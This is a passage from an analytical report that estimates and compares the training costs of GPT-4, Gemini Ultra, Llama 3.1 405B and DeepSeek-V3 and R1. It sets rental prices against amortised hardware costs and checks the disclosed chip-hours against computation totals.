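The published figures differ mostly because they measure different things, but each figure is also uncertain. Cottier and colleagues give a general 90 percent range for their amortised cost estimates, which for GPT-4 runs from $12 million to $160 million. They consider their purchase price estimates accurate to within a factor of two, which for GPT-4 means $400 million to $1.6 billion.

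The most useful missing fact about the rental cost is the price in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, so that price may not have matched any market rate.

It is also somewhat unclear which stages of training to count. According to the leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on text first and then on another 2 trillion tokens to teach it to handle images. The leaked FLOP total matches the 13 trillion text tokens alone, so the estimates built on it probably leave out the image stage. If each of the later tokens took as much computation as the earlier ones, they would add about 15 percent, or $12 million at the Stanford price. The estimates probably also omit the reinforcement learning from human feedback that OpenAI used to turn the trained model into a product. OpenAI gave no figure for that stage.

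## The cost of Gemini Ultra

Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first three Gemini models, in December 2023. It trained the model on TPUs, which it designs for its own use and did not sell at the time. The usual methods of estimating training cost rely on the price of buying finished chips from a supplier or renting them from a cloud company, and Google did neither. The two best-known estimates, which deal with this problem in different ways, are $30 million and $191 million.

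### What is known about the run

Google trained Gemini Ultra on "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators", according to its technical report (quoted by Data Center Dynamics). Google groups these chips into "SuperPods" of 4,096 and linked SuperPods in several data centres for the run. It kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each SuperPod as spares, so the run reserved slightly more chips than it used (technical report, infrastructure section, reposted by HackerNoon). Training took around 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*.

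Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.4 times its figure for GPT-4, and labels the estimate "low-precision". The estimate combines what is known about the hardware with an inference from test results. For the inference, Epoch AI fits a curve relating computation to the score on each test, based on models whose training computation is known, and uses these curves to estimate a new model's computation from its scores. When it tried this on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put Gemini Ultra anywhere from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the lower figure is barely above GPT-4's.

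The estimate may also be too low. Epoch AI fitted its curves to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, which came out after Gemini Ultra. Older models generally needed more computation to reach the same score, so if Epoch AI used the same curves for Ultra, they probably underestimate the computation used to train it.

### The $191 million estimate

Stanford HAI estimated that Gemini Ultra cost $191,400,000 to train, using the same rental method as for GPT-4. Because Google is also the cloud provider, the estimate is based on the price it charged outside customers.

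The total is suspiciously round next to GPT-4's $78,352,034, and it equals exactly

**55,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $1.45 an hour**

The 2,400 hours are the 100 days of training, and 55,000 chips would fill between 13 and 14 SuperPods. Other combinations could also give 132 million chip-hours, so these inputs are inferred, but they are consistent with the computation estimate. A TPU v4 has a peak speed of about 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 132 million chip-hours at that speed would give 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 38 percent of that, which is an ordinary level of utilisation.

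The 2025 edition put the cost at $192 million, again based on cloud rental prices, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*. The change of 0.3 percent from the earlier estimate is too small to suggest new evidence about the run. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on training costs, but it reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped disclosing the training time and dataset size of several of their largest models. Cost estimates depend partly on this information.

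### Pricing a chip that was not for sale

Cottier and colleagues needed a starting price for the hardware to estimate how much value it lost during the run. They made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the market price of similar chips, then took a middle value.

1. They began with Nvidia's H100, which they thought cost $8,665 to manufacture, including its share of the server and network.
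2. A TPU v4 is 28 percent as fast, so they scaled the cost down to 28 percent.
3. The TPU v4 dates from 2021, when a given amount of computing speed cost more than it did at the H100's release in September 2022. They multiplied by 1.48 to allow for that, which gives about $3,600.
4. Dividing by roughly 1.64, their ratio of server cost to chip cost, leaves about $2,200 for the chip alone. This is the low estimate.
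5. For the high estimate, they asked what a TPU v4 would have sold for if buyers had valued its speed as they valued the speed of Nvidia's chips. The answer was $12,119, slightly below the 2022 price of an A100.
6. The middle value is the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together), which comes to $5,176.

The low estimate leaves out the cost of designing the chip, the added cost of smaller production volumes and the expense of working with Broadcom, Google's design partner. The high estimate includes Nvidia's markup, which Google avoids by making its own chips. The real cost is probably between the two, but no evidence favours the middle in particular. Using the geometric mean, $5,176, assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

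Scaling by speed is also a rough way to estimate manufacturing cost, which depends on the chip's size, memory and production process. A chip with 28 percent of the speed may well need more than 28 percent of the materials.

Design costs are harder to assign to a single training run, and more data about manufacturing wouldn't help. A company that buys chips pays part of their design cost with each chip, through the supplier's margin, while a company that designs its own pays a large sum up front. The share of that sum that belongs to any one training run depends on how many chips the company eventually builds and what else it uses them for. Google had already spent this money when it decided to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, but chip design would be one of the main expenses for a company considering whether to copy Google's approach.

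### From $5,176 to $30 million

The rest of the estimate follows the general amortised method. Cottier and colleagues' paper doesn't work through Gemini Ultra's cost step by step, but they have published their code and data. The 132 million chip-hours inferred from the Stanford figure give a result close to theirs.

1. With its share of the server and network, each TPU costs $5,176 × 1.64 × 1.23, or about $10,400. The same calculation for an A100 gives $30,600.
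2. The method counts a TPU's age from its announcement, in this case around the middle of 2021. Counting back from publication, with 100 days for training and 60 for evaluation and writing, puts the start of the run in mid-2023. After two years a chip keeps 52 percent of its value, or about $5,500.
3. At that value, a chip loses about 20 cents for each hour of use. Over 132 million chip-hours, the loss is $26.6 million.
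4. Electricity adds about $2.9 million.

The total is $29.5 million, against the published $30 million.

The electricity figure comes from the run's power requirement, which Cottier and colleagues put at 35 megawatts, the highest for any model in their study. They multiplied the number of chips by the rated power of each, including its share of the server, and added a tenth for cooling and power distribution. Google needed this much capacity across all the data centres involved, but the run consumed much less, because TPUs draw only about 43 percent of their rated power on average. Average consumption was therefore about 15 megawatts, or 36 million kilowatt-hours over 100 days. The $2.9 million figure assumes a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

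Based on the study's 90 percent range for TPUs, the amortised cost could be from $6 million to $150 million, and even the top of that range is below the Stanford figure.

### Where the sixfold gap comes from

Inflation doesn't explain the difference between the two estimates. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) reports the amortised series in constant 2023 dollars, and the run took place in 2023. A difference in chip-hours doesn't seem to explain it either, since both estimates are consistent with 132 million chip-hours. If Google actually used 75,000 chips for the same 100 days, both estimates would rise by 36 percent and their ratio would stay the same.

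That leaves the price of an hour. The table keeps the chip-hours fixed and changes only the price.

| How the TPU v4 is priced | Per chip-hour | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost ($2,203 a chip) | 11 cents | $14 million |
| Middle estimate ($5,176) | 22 cents | $30 million |
| Price of a comparable Nvidia chip ($12,119) | 49 cents | $65 million |
| Google's inferred cloud price | $1.45 | $191 million |

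(The first three rows are amortised costs, including electricity.)

The cost in the third row is 2.2 times that in the second because it includes the rest of a chip supplier's margin. The cost in the fourth row is another 2.9 times higher because it replaces the owner's loss with what a cloud company charges its customers, which also has to cover the company's other costs and its profit.

For GPT-4, the rental estimate was only twice the amortised one. Pricing Gemini Ultra's chips like Nvidia's lowers its ratio to 2.9, which removes most of the gap between the two models. The remaining gap may mean that Google's published TPU prices were high and that large customers negotiated them down.

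### Why its rank depends on the measure

Gemini Ultra cost 2.4 times as much as GPT-4 on the rental measure and a quarter less on the amortised one.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 57 million | 132 million |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.37 | $1.45 |
| Rental cost | $78 million | $191 million |
| Amortised cost per chip-hour | 70 cents | 22 cents |
| Amortised cost | $40 million | $30 million |

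Google used 2.3 times as many chip-hours as OpenAI. The rental prices per chip-hour are almost the same, so Google's rental estimate is higher mostly because it used more chip-hours. On the amortised measure, each of Google's chip-hours cost about a third as much as OpenAI's, so Google's total is lower.

The rental ranking is more reliable than the amortised one, which would reverse if a TPU v4 cost Google more than about $7,200, a figure well within the range of estimates. The claim that Gemini Ultra was cheaper to train than GPT-4 therefore depends on a guess about Google's chip costs. Even if it was cheaper, Gemini Ultra's training run was probably more than twice as large as GPT-4's.

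The same doubt affects estimates of how fast training costs have grown. The estimate of 2.4-fold yearly growth in amortised cost uses 41 models, 19 of which have TPU-based cost estimates. Without those 19, Cottier and colleagues find that costs grew about threefold a year. Errors in pricing TPUs can't explain all of the difference, because some of it must come from removing most of Google's models from the sample.

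### The staff share

Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff accounted for 49 percent of Gemini Ultra's development cost, the highest share among the four models for which they made this estimate. They expected that share to be unusually high for a leading model.

Cheap chips raise the share of the total cost that goes to staff. Multiplying the cost of the final run by 2.2, the median factor for experiments, gives about $65 million for hardware and electricity. If that was 51 percent of the total, staff made up the other 49 percent, or about $62 million, and the whole project cost about $127 million. If TPUs were priced like comparable Nvidia chips, hardware and electricity would come to $143 million, and the same staff would make up only 30 percent, near the bottom of the range for the four models.

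The other reason is that Gemini's report lists 941 contributors, while GPT-4's lists 284. Cottier and colleagues assumed that 428 of Gemini's contributors spent only about 1 percent of their time on it, but still suspected that their staff estimate was too high. A long author list may reflect how a company gives credit as much as the amount of work involved.

### Which figure to use

The $30 million figure better reflects Google's own costs if the chips would otherwise have sat idle. But Google rents TPUs to cloud customers. If customers were waiting for that capacity, the real cost was closer to the rental figure, less any discounts and the expense of serving them.

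The rental figure of $191 million is the appropriate starting point for a developer without its own chips. But as with GPT-4, that rate requires a three-year commitment, which would cost about $2.1 billion for 55,000 chips. The rental figure is also the appropriate one to compare with Cotra's projection.

At $10,400 a chip, 55,000 TPUs cost about $570 million, less than the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware. A company outside Google would have had to buy comparable hardware from Nvidia, and at the high estimate of $12,119 a chip, the same cluster would cost about $1.3 billion.

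Google has since begun to sell TPUs. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, November 2025) reported that several firms were buying them. Those sales could eventually provide a market price for newer TPUs, but that price would include Google's margin, so it would not show what the chips cost Google to make.

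## Llama 3.1 405B and costs worked out from disclosed GPU-hours

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of a family of three language models, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Meta also published the number of chip-hours the training run took, which OpenAI and Google did not do for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The run's cost can therefore be estimated from the published hours and a price per chip-hour, without relying on a leak or a guess about utilisation. Different choices of price alone produce estimates as far apart as $50 million and $170 million.

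Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's figures. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the use of up to 16,384 H100s, and utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed similar details for its much smaller DeepSeek-V3 run.

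Epoch AI labels its computation figure for Llama "high-precision" and those for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra "low-precision". It also used Llama to test its method of inferring computation from test scores. With Llama's true total held back, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low.

### The rental cost

The rental cost is 30.84 million times the price of an H100-hour.

| Price per H100-hour | Where the price comes from | Rental cost |
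|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Low end of the range in Denain and Wu | $46 million |
| $2.00 | Roughly the middle of the range Epoch AI used for xAI's Grok 4 | $62 million |
| $3.00 | High end of the range in Denain and Wu | $93 million |
| $4.50 | Nebius's on-demand price from October 2026 | $139 million |

The first three prices are the relevant ones for a large developer. Denain and Wu gave an 80% probability that the price was between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI's range for Grok 4 was much narrower, $1.90 to $2.20. At those prices, training Llama would have cost between $59 million and $68 million.

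But both ranges were meant for slightly later runs. Meta probably trained Llama in the first half of 2024, when the H100 was newer, and a large customer may have had to pay more than $2 an hour. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the H100's computing speed per dollar of purchase price at 1.7 times the A100's. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast, so it should cost about 1.9 times as much. If rents follow purchase prices, the A100 rate of $1.37 an hour used in Stanford's GPT-4 estimate becomes roughly $2.55 for an H100, and Llama's rental cost becomes roughly $79 million.

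### The amortised cost

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own production clusters, so it paid no rent for the GPUs. Calculating the amortised cost requires the hardware's purchase price as well as the GPU-hours.

1. **Price of a chip.** Stanford HAI gives the H100 22 billion FLOP per second per dollar. At a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that implies about $45,000. The same calculation for the A100 gives $24,000, close to the $24,900 that Cottier and colleagues' method gives for an A100 with its share of the server. The $45,000 therefore probably includes the server too.
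2. **Network.** Adding 23 percent brings the price to about $55,400.
3. **Value when training began.** With the delivery and writing times that Cottier and colleagues assume, a 90-day run began in late February 2024. By then a chip was 1.2 years old and had kept 68 percent of its price, or $37,800.
4. **Loss during the run.** At that value, a chip loses $1.39 for each hour of use. Over 30.84 million hours, the loss is $42.9 million.
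5. **Electricity.** Stanford HAI puts the run's power requirement at 25.3 megawatts. If the machines drew three-quarters of that for as long as 16,384 chips need to use up the disclosed hours, they consumed 36 million kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents each, that costs $2.9 million.

The total is about $46 million. Epoch AI gives $50 million in 2023 dollars, in a table that rounds most costs to one significant figure, so the two estimates agree to the precision given. If the $45,000 had been the price of the chip alone, the total would have been $73 million.

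The weakest input is again the purchase price. Meta designed its own servers, called Grand Teton, and its own network. Cottier and colleagues based their server prices on Nvidia's complete DGX systems because they found little information on what large buyers pay for the parts. Meta may well have paid less than $45,000 a chip, in which case the amortised estimate is too high.

On these figures, the full purchase price of the 16,384 chips, with servers and network, comes to about $910 million, or 20 times the amortised cost. The cluster was larger than the run needed, with 24,576 chips in eight groups of 3,072, and would have cost $1.4 billion at the same price per chip. The $910 million figure is the better measure of the hardware behind Llama, since Meta could use the remaining third of the chips for other work.

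### Checking the hours against the computation

Meta's figures can be checked against each other, starting with the FLOP total. *Compute-intensive models*, a copy of Epoch AI's database, lists 15.6 trillion training tokens. The calculation 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the published total. It includes all the parameters because Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, in which every token passes through the whole network.

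The next step is to convert that total into hours. Meta reported different levels of utilisation for three set-ups: 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384 chips, and 38 percent on 16,384 chips with very long texts. At 41 percent,

**3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.41 × 3,600) = 26.0 million chip-hours**

This is 4.8 million GPU-hours short of the disclosed figure. Even at 38 percent of peak, the formula gives only 28.1 million. The chips averaged 35 percent of their peak over all the disclosed hours.

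Part of the shortfall probably arises because multiplying parameters by tokens by six leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. That work grows with the length of the text. In its benchmarking instructions for this model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9 percent more than the simple formula gives. With Nvidia's count, the run takes 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 28.3 million chip-hours at 41 percent utilization.

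The rest could be lost time. Meta reported that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time went on useful training, and the calculated 28.3 million GPU-hours are 92 percent of the disclosed 30.84 million. The inputs are too uncertain to support so close a match, because it depends on Meta having counted attention when it calculated utilisation, and Meta didn't use the same set-up throughout. If Meta didn't count attention, the gap grows, but only to 16 percent of the disclosed hours. Either way, the disclosed hours are about what a run of this size should take.

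Meta's utilisation figures are for 16-bit numbers, so we know the model was trained in that format. Wrongly assuming 8-bit training at the same utilisation would give an estimate of 13 million chip-hours, less than half the real figure.

Stanford HAI puts the length of training at approximately 90 days. Running 16,384 chips for that long would use 35.4 million chip-hours, 15 percent more than the 30.84 million Meta disclosed. Meta probably didn't use all of the chips from the beginning, since one of its three set-ups had only 8,192. As an illustration, 23 days on 8,192 chips followed by 67 days on 16,384 would use about the disclosed total. Multiplying a maximum chip count by the length of a run therefore tends to overstate the chip-hours, and the estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both depend on that multiplication.

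### What the 30.84 million hours include

Meta listed the GPU-hours for the smaller Llama 3.1 models separately, with 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.0 million for the 70-billion one. The whole family took 39.3 million. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, gave that total as the figure for the 405B model, which overstates its hours by 27 percent and, at $2 an hour, its cost by $17 million. Meta also trained the smaller models on a different type of network, so their hours are unlikely to have ended up in Meta's 405B figure by accident.

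During one 54-day period, Llama 3.1 405B's training run stopped 466 times, or about once every three hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance or changes to the settings. The other 419 were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of them. Because all the chips work in step, the whole job could have to restart if one failed, and the other 16,383 cost just as much while they waited.

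Meta defines training time as "the total GPU time required for training each model", which leaves it unclear whether time the GPUs spent waiting is included. It appears to be, because the productive hours implied by the utilisation figures are fewer than the disclosed total. If Meta excluded waiting time, the run took at most 34.3 million GPU-hours in total, which would add no more than $7 million to the rental cost at $2 per GPU-hour.

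**Post-training.** After pretraining, Meta put the model through six rounds of further training, using examples of good answers and human judgements of which of two answers was better. It is unclear whether the definition of training time covers this stage, but we can put an upper limit on the training that used example answers. Meta trained its largest models on these examples for up to 9,000 steps, apparently in each round. Even if every step had used 16 million tokens, the largest batch in pretraining, six rounds would come to 864 billion tokens, or 5.5 percent of the pretraining total. That would cost about $3.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and the real batches were probably much smaller.

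The bound leaves out the cost of training on human judgements and of generating answers for the model to learn from, typically 10 to 30 per prompt. Meta tried a reinforcement learning method for training on human judgements but preferred a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, partly because it needed less computation. So post-training is unlikely to change the estimate much for Llama. For later models with long reinforcement learning stages, leaving out these costs could make the estimate much too low.

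The total almost certainly excludes Meta's experiments. To choose the model's size, Meta trained a series of small models using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP each. A hundred of the largest would have needed less than 3 percent of the final run's computation. Meta also tested small datasets by finishing the training of a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP each time. It didn't publish a total for its experiments. Applying Cottier and colleagues' median factor of 2.2 for experiments would raise the rental cost from $62 million to $136 million, but Meta's disclosures don't show whether that factor fits Llama.

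### Why Stanford's figure is $170 million

Stanford HAI and Epoch AI used cloud rental prices to estimate that Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million to train, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's own amortised estimate is $50 million.

Dividing $170 million by the disclosed hours gives $5.51 per H100-hour. The price is still above an ordinary one using either the mistaken family total ($4.33 an hour) or 16,384 chips running for 90 days ($4.80). At $2 an hour, a cost of $170 million would require 85 million chip-hours, or 216 days on all 16,384 chips, so the hourly price must account for most of the gap.

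The gap is similar for xAI's Grok-2, another model trained on H100s. Stanford HAI estimates that it cost $107 million, and Epoch AI's amortised figure is $30 million, a ratio of 3.6, compared with 3.4 for Llama. For GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on A100s, the ratio is 2. The rental estimates seem to use an unusually high price for the H100.

The procedure that Cottier and colleagues describe could easily have produced such a price. It starts from the developer's most likely cloud company. Google has its own cloud and OpenAI used Microsoft's, but Meta had no equally obvious match. When there is no price for the exact combination of chip, company and date, the procedure uses the nearest available one. The published price data ended in 2023, soon after the H100 came out, so it included few H100 prices, and those had had little time to fall. Stanford HAI and Epoch AI may have updated the data for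 the 2025 edition, so this explanation is only probable.

The $5.51 is also hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's other figures. Its estimates imply that 10²⁴ FLOP of training cost $3.7 million for GPT-4 and $4.5 million for Llama. That would mean computation became 20 percent more expensive on a newer chip, even though the same publication rates that chip as 1.7 times better value.

The table goes from the lower published figure to the higher one, using the same 30.84 million hours throughout.

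| Price basis | Per H100-hour | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost by the hardware, plus electricity | $1.49 | $46 million |
| Rent for a large customer | $2.00 | $62 million |
| Price implied by Stanford HAI's estimate | $5.51 | $170 million |

The published figures use different methods, but the choice between owning and renting explains only a small part of the difference between them. Using rental prices instead of ownership costs raises the estimate by about a third, while changing from one rental price to another multiplies it by 2.8.

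The $170 million figure is still a reasonable estimate for a customer who pays a high public price for H100s and cannot negotiate. It is much too high for Meta, and too high for a developer that rents on the same scale. However, Cotra priced computation in her projection at a public rental rate, not a negotiated one. A comparison that strictly follows her convention would also use a list price for Llama, so $170 million is a useful upper estimate there.

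### How much the disclosure narrows the range

The disclosed GPU-hours narrow the range of possible rental costs from a factor of six to a factor of two. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, they put the cost between $46 million and $93 million. With only the FLOP total, an outsider would have had to guess the utilisation. It is usually between 20 and 60 percent, which implies between 18 million and 53 million chip-hours, or $27 million to $160 million at the same prices.

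The disclosed GPU-hours also narrow the amortised estimate. Cottier and colleagues' general 90 percent range would run from $14 million to $180 million around a central figure of $46 million. Much of that width comes from uncertainty about chip-hours, which are known here. Uncertainty about the hardware price, a factor of two, leaves a range of about $24 million to $89 million.

Uncertainty about what the hours include affects the estimate even less. Lost time could add at most 11 percent, and the part of post-training whose size can be bounded could add 5.5 percent. Together they would raise a $62 million estimate to about $72 million, a smaller increase than paying $2.50 per GPU-hour instead of $2.00 would cause.

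More technical detail from Meta would therefore add little to the cost estimate. The invoices for Meta's servers, or a contract from early 2024 for a similar number of H100s, would be more useful. Until one of these becomes public, comparisons between runs on the same chip are more reliable than the dollar amounts. Llama 3.1 405B used 4.4 times as many H100-hours as the 70-billion-parameter model, so it cost 4.4 times as much if the hourly price was the same for both.

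## DeepSeek-V3 and what later open-weight reports disclose

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Training it took less than a tenth of the computation that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so it was not among the largest runs. It belongs in this comparison because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total training cost of $5.576 million.

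The stock market reacted a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through a problem before answering. Nvidia lost a record $600 billion of market value in one day. TechSpot attributed the loss to the claim that DeepSeek had needed only a fraction of its American rivals' resources. If a leading model could be trained for $6 million, spending billions on chips seemed hard to justify.

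That reasoning compared the rental cost of one run with the capital budgets of whole companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fairer comparison, since DeepSeek claimed similar performance for V3. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the cost of training Sonnet at "a few $10M's". V3 was therefore several times cheaper to train than a slightly older rival, which is impressive but far short of a thousand times cheaper.

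### The calculation behind $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. It computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, and there were 14.8 trillion tokens:

**14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million chip-hours**

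DeepSeek added two shorter stages and multiplied by $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek assumed a market rate of $2 per GPU-hour. It probably didn't pay that rate, because it runs most of its own data centres. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the range used for Llama, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

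In January 2025 Epoch AI checked the disclosed hours, which some commentators had doubted, and found them, if anything, high. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over the disclosed hours, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumed a model of H800 with an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which gives a utilisation of 23 percent. The technology newsletter Stratechery credits the cluster with a higher peak, which gives about 18 percent. Both are near the bottom of the usual range or below it. If DeepSeek had reported only a tenth of its real hours, its true utilisation would have been around 2 percent, which would be extremely wasteful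 for a team this skilled.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to predict a similar figure, 2.5 million chip-hours. But these checks all rely on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens, which nobody outside the company can verify, although anyone can download V3 and count its parameters. If DeepSeek had secretly trained on twice as much data, the chip-hours would have doubled and these checks would not have detected it.

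The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in December 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. It also took 11 to 12 times as much computation. DeepSeek and Meta each got about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, so at equal hourly prices they would have paid almost the same for a given amount of computation. V3 was cheap because it needed less computation to reach its level of performance.

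### What the figure leaves out

The main omission, which DeepSeek states directly after giving the total, is the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it contributes.) Multiplying chip-hours by a rental price also leaves out salaries, data collection and any time the chips stood idle between runs.

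During post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours in the table can hardly include training that model, since DeepSeek later reported 101,000 chip-hours for the first stage of R1 alone.

Buying 2,048 chips would cost $113 million at the $55,400 per chip estimated for Meta's H100s, including servers and networking. It would cost $66 million at about $32,000 per chip, the figure implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek's whole fleet. The cluster therefore cost roughly 12 to 20 times the headline figure, a ratio close to those for GPT-4 and Llama.

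### The dispute over the wider cost

The fleet estimate comes from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which SemiAnalysis published four days after Nvidia's shares fell. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong" as the cost of V3, and compared quoting it to pricing a product by one item on its parts list.

Patel and colleagues based their case mainly on how many chips DeepSeek could use. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, spun off DeepSeek in 2023, and the two still shared hardware. Patel and colleagues believed the two companies had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more of the weaker H20s on order. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They also pointed to the research behind V3, such as multi-head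 latent attention, which greatly reduces the memory the model needs when answering and took a team several months to develop.

By contrast, Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting, and Stratechery called the reported chip-hours plausible. Epoch AI noted that its own figures left out experiments, staff and overheads, and Stratechery wrote that the $5.6 million covered only the final run. Patel and colleagues offered no competing count of the final run's chip-hours, so the two sides were mostly answering different questions.

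TechSpot reported the $1.6 billion as a claim about DeepSeek's "true costs", which is as misleadingly high as the $5.6 million is misleadingly low. The chips were also used to serve customers and to trade for the hedge fund, whereas V3's pretraining occupied 2,048 of them for less than two months. The chip count is also uncertain. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but this may not be independent support. Stratechery's guess is that he was repeating a November 2024 post by Patel about "over 50k Hopper GPUs", a category that includes the H800 and the H20.

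The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for the V3 project from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The low end fits if V3's run was 10 to 23 percent of a year's research computation, as final runs were at the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, which would put that year's total at $25 million to $58 million. The high end fits if 20,000 H800s and H100s ran all year at $2 an hour, which comes to $350 million. But that assumes all of them were used only for research, which contradicts SemiAnalysis's account of how the companies used them. Tens of millions seems the better guess for the computation behind V3, though the 10 to 23 percent share comes from other companies.

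### The R1 figure

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate, because the number would reveal more chips than the company's story allowed. The number appeared in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of the *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper in the journal *Nature*:

- 512 H800s ran for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning: 101,000 chip-hours.
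- Creating examples for the next stage took 5,000 chip-hours.
- The same 512 chips ran for about 80 hours to train R1 itself: 41,000 chip-hours.

Converting DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 took a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A Reuters report carried by CTV News described this as much lower than the figures for American rivals. It excludes the cost of the base model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives as about $6 million. The more exact figure for the base model is $5.58 million, which brings the combined cost to $5.87 million. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, for which DeepSeek gave no hours.

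If the figure is right, the final R1 runs needed far fewer chips than SemiAnalysis implied, and Epoch AI's January 2025 estimate of about $1 million was more than three times too high. Epoch AI had assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 attempted answers per question, and had named batch size as its largest uncertainty.

The *Nature* version suggests that Epoch AI's assumed batch size may have been far too large. For a smaller model trained in the same way, DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per step instead of 65,536. If R1-Zero used the same batch and Epoch AI's other assumptions hold, its reinforcement learning took only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 101,000 chip-hours would mean a utilisation of around 1 percent. That would be at the low end of the 1 to 10 percent that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning in their appendix. The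 stage would then have added 0.15 percent to V3's FLOP but 4 percent to its chip-hours.

### What later reports disclose

Publishing a table of chip-hours, as V3 did, did not become standard practice. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation for 41 open-model releases against 24 requirements for disclosing pretraining. Only two met the requirement on compute used in the final run. The test is strict, and some of the others did give chip-hours or a FLOP budget, but without enough detail about the method or the stage of training. The earliest DeepSeek model checked scored 6 out of 24, and the latest scored 3. Mistral's models scored between 1 and 3.

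Meta kept publishing chip-hours for Llama 4, released in April 2025. The Llama 4 model card, reproduced on NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page, lists 5.0 million H100-hours for pretraining Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. It also gives active parameters and approximate token counts, so readers can check the chip-hours the same way as V3's.

DeepSeek disclosed less about its next major model. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no cost table like the one for V3, and the description of the training set-up covers batch sizes and learning rates but not chip-hours. It does give what the parameters-and-tokens formula needs. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

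**6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

Estimating the cost from this requires a guess about the hardware. If DeepSeek got as much computation from each chip-hour as in V3's pretraining, the run took the equivalent of 7.9 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. With Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining utilisation and hourly price, the cost could be from $12 million to $55 million.

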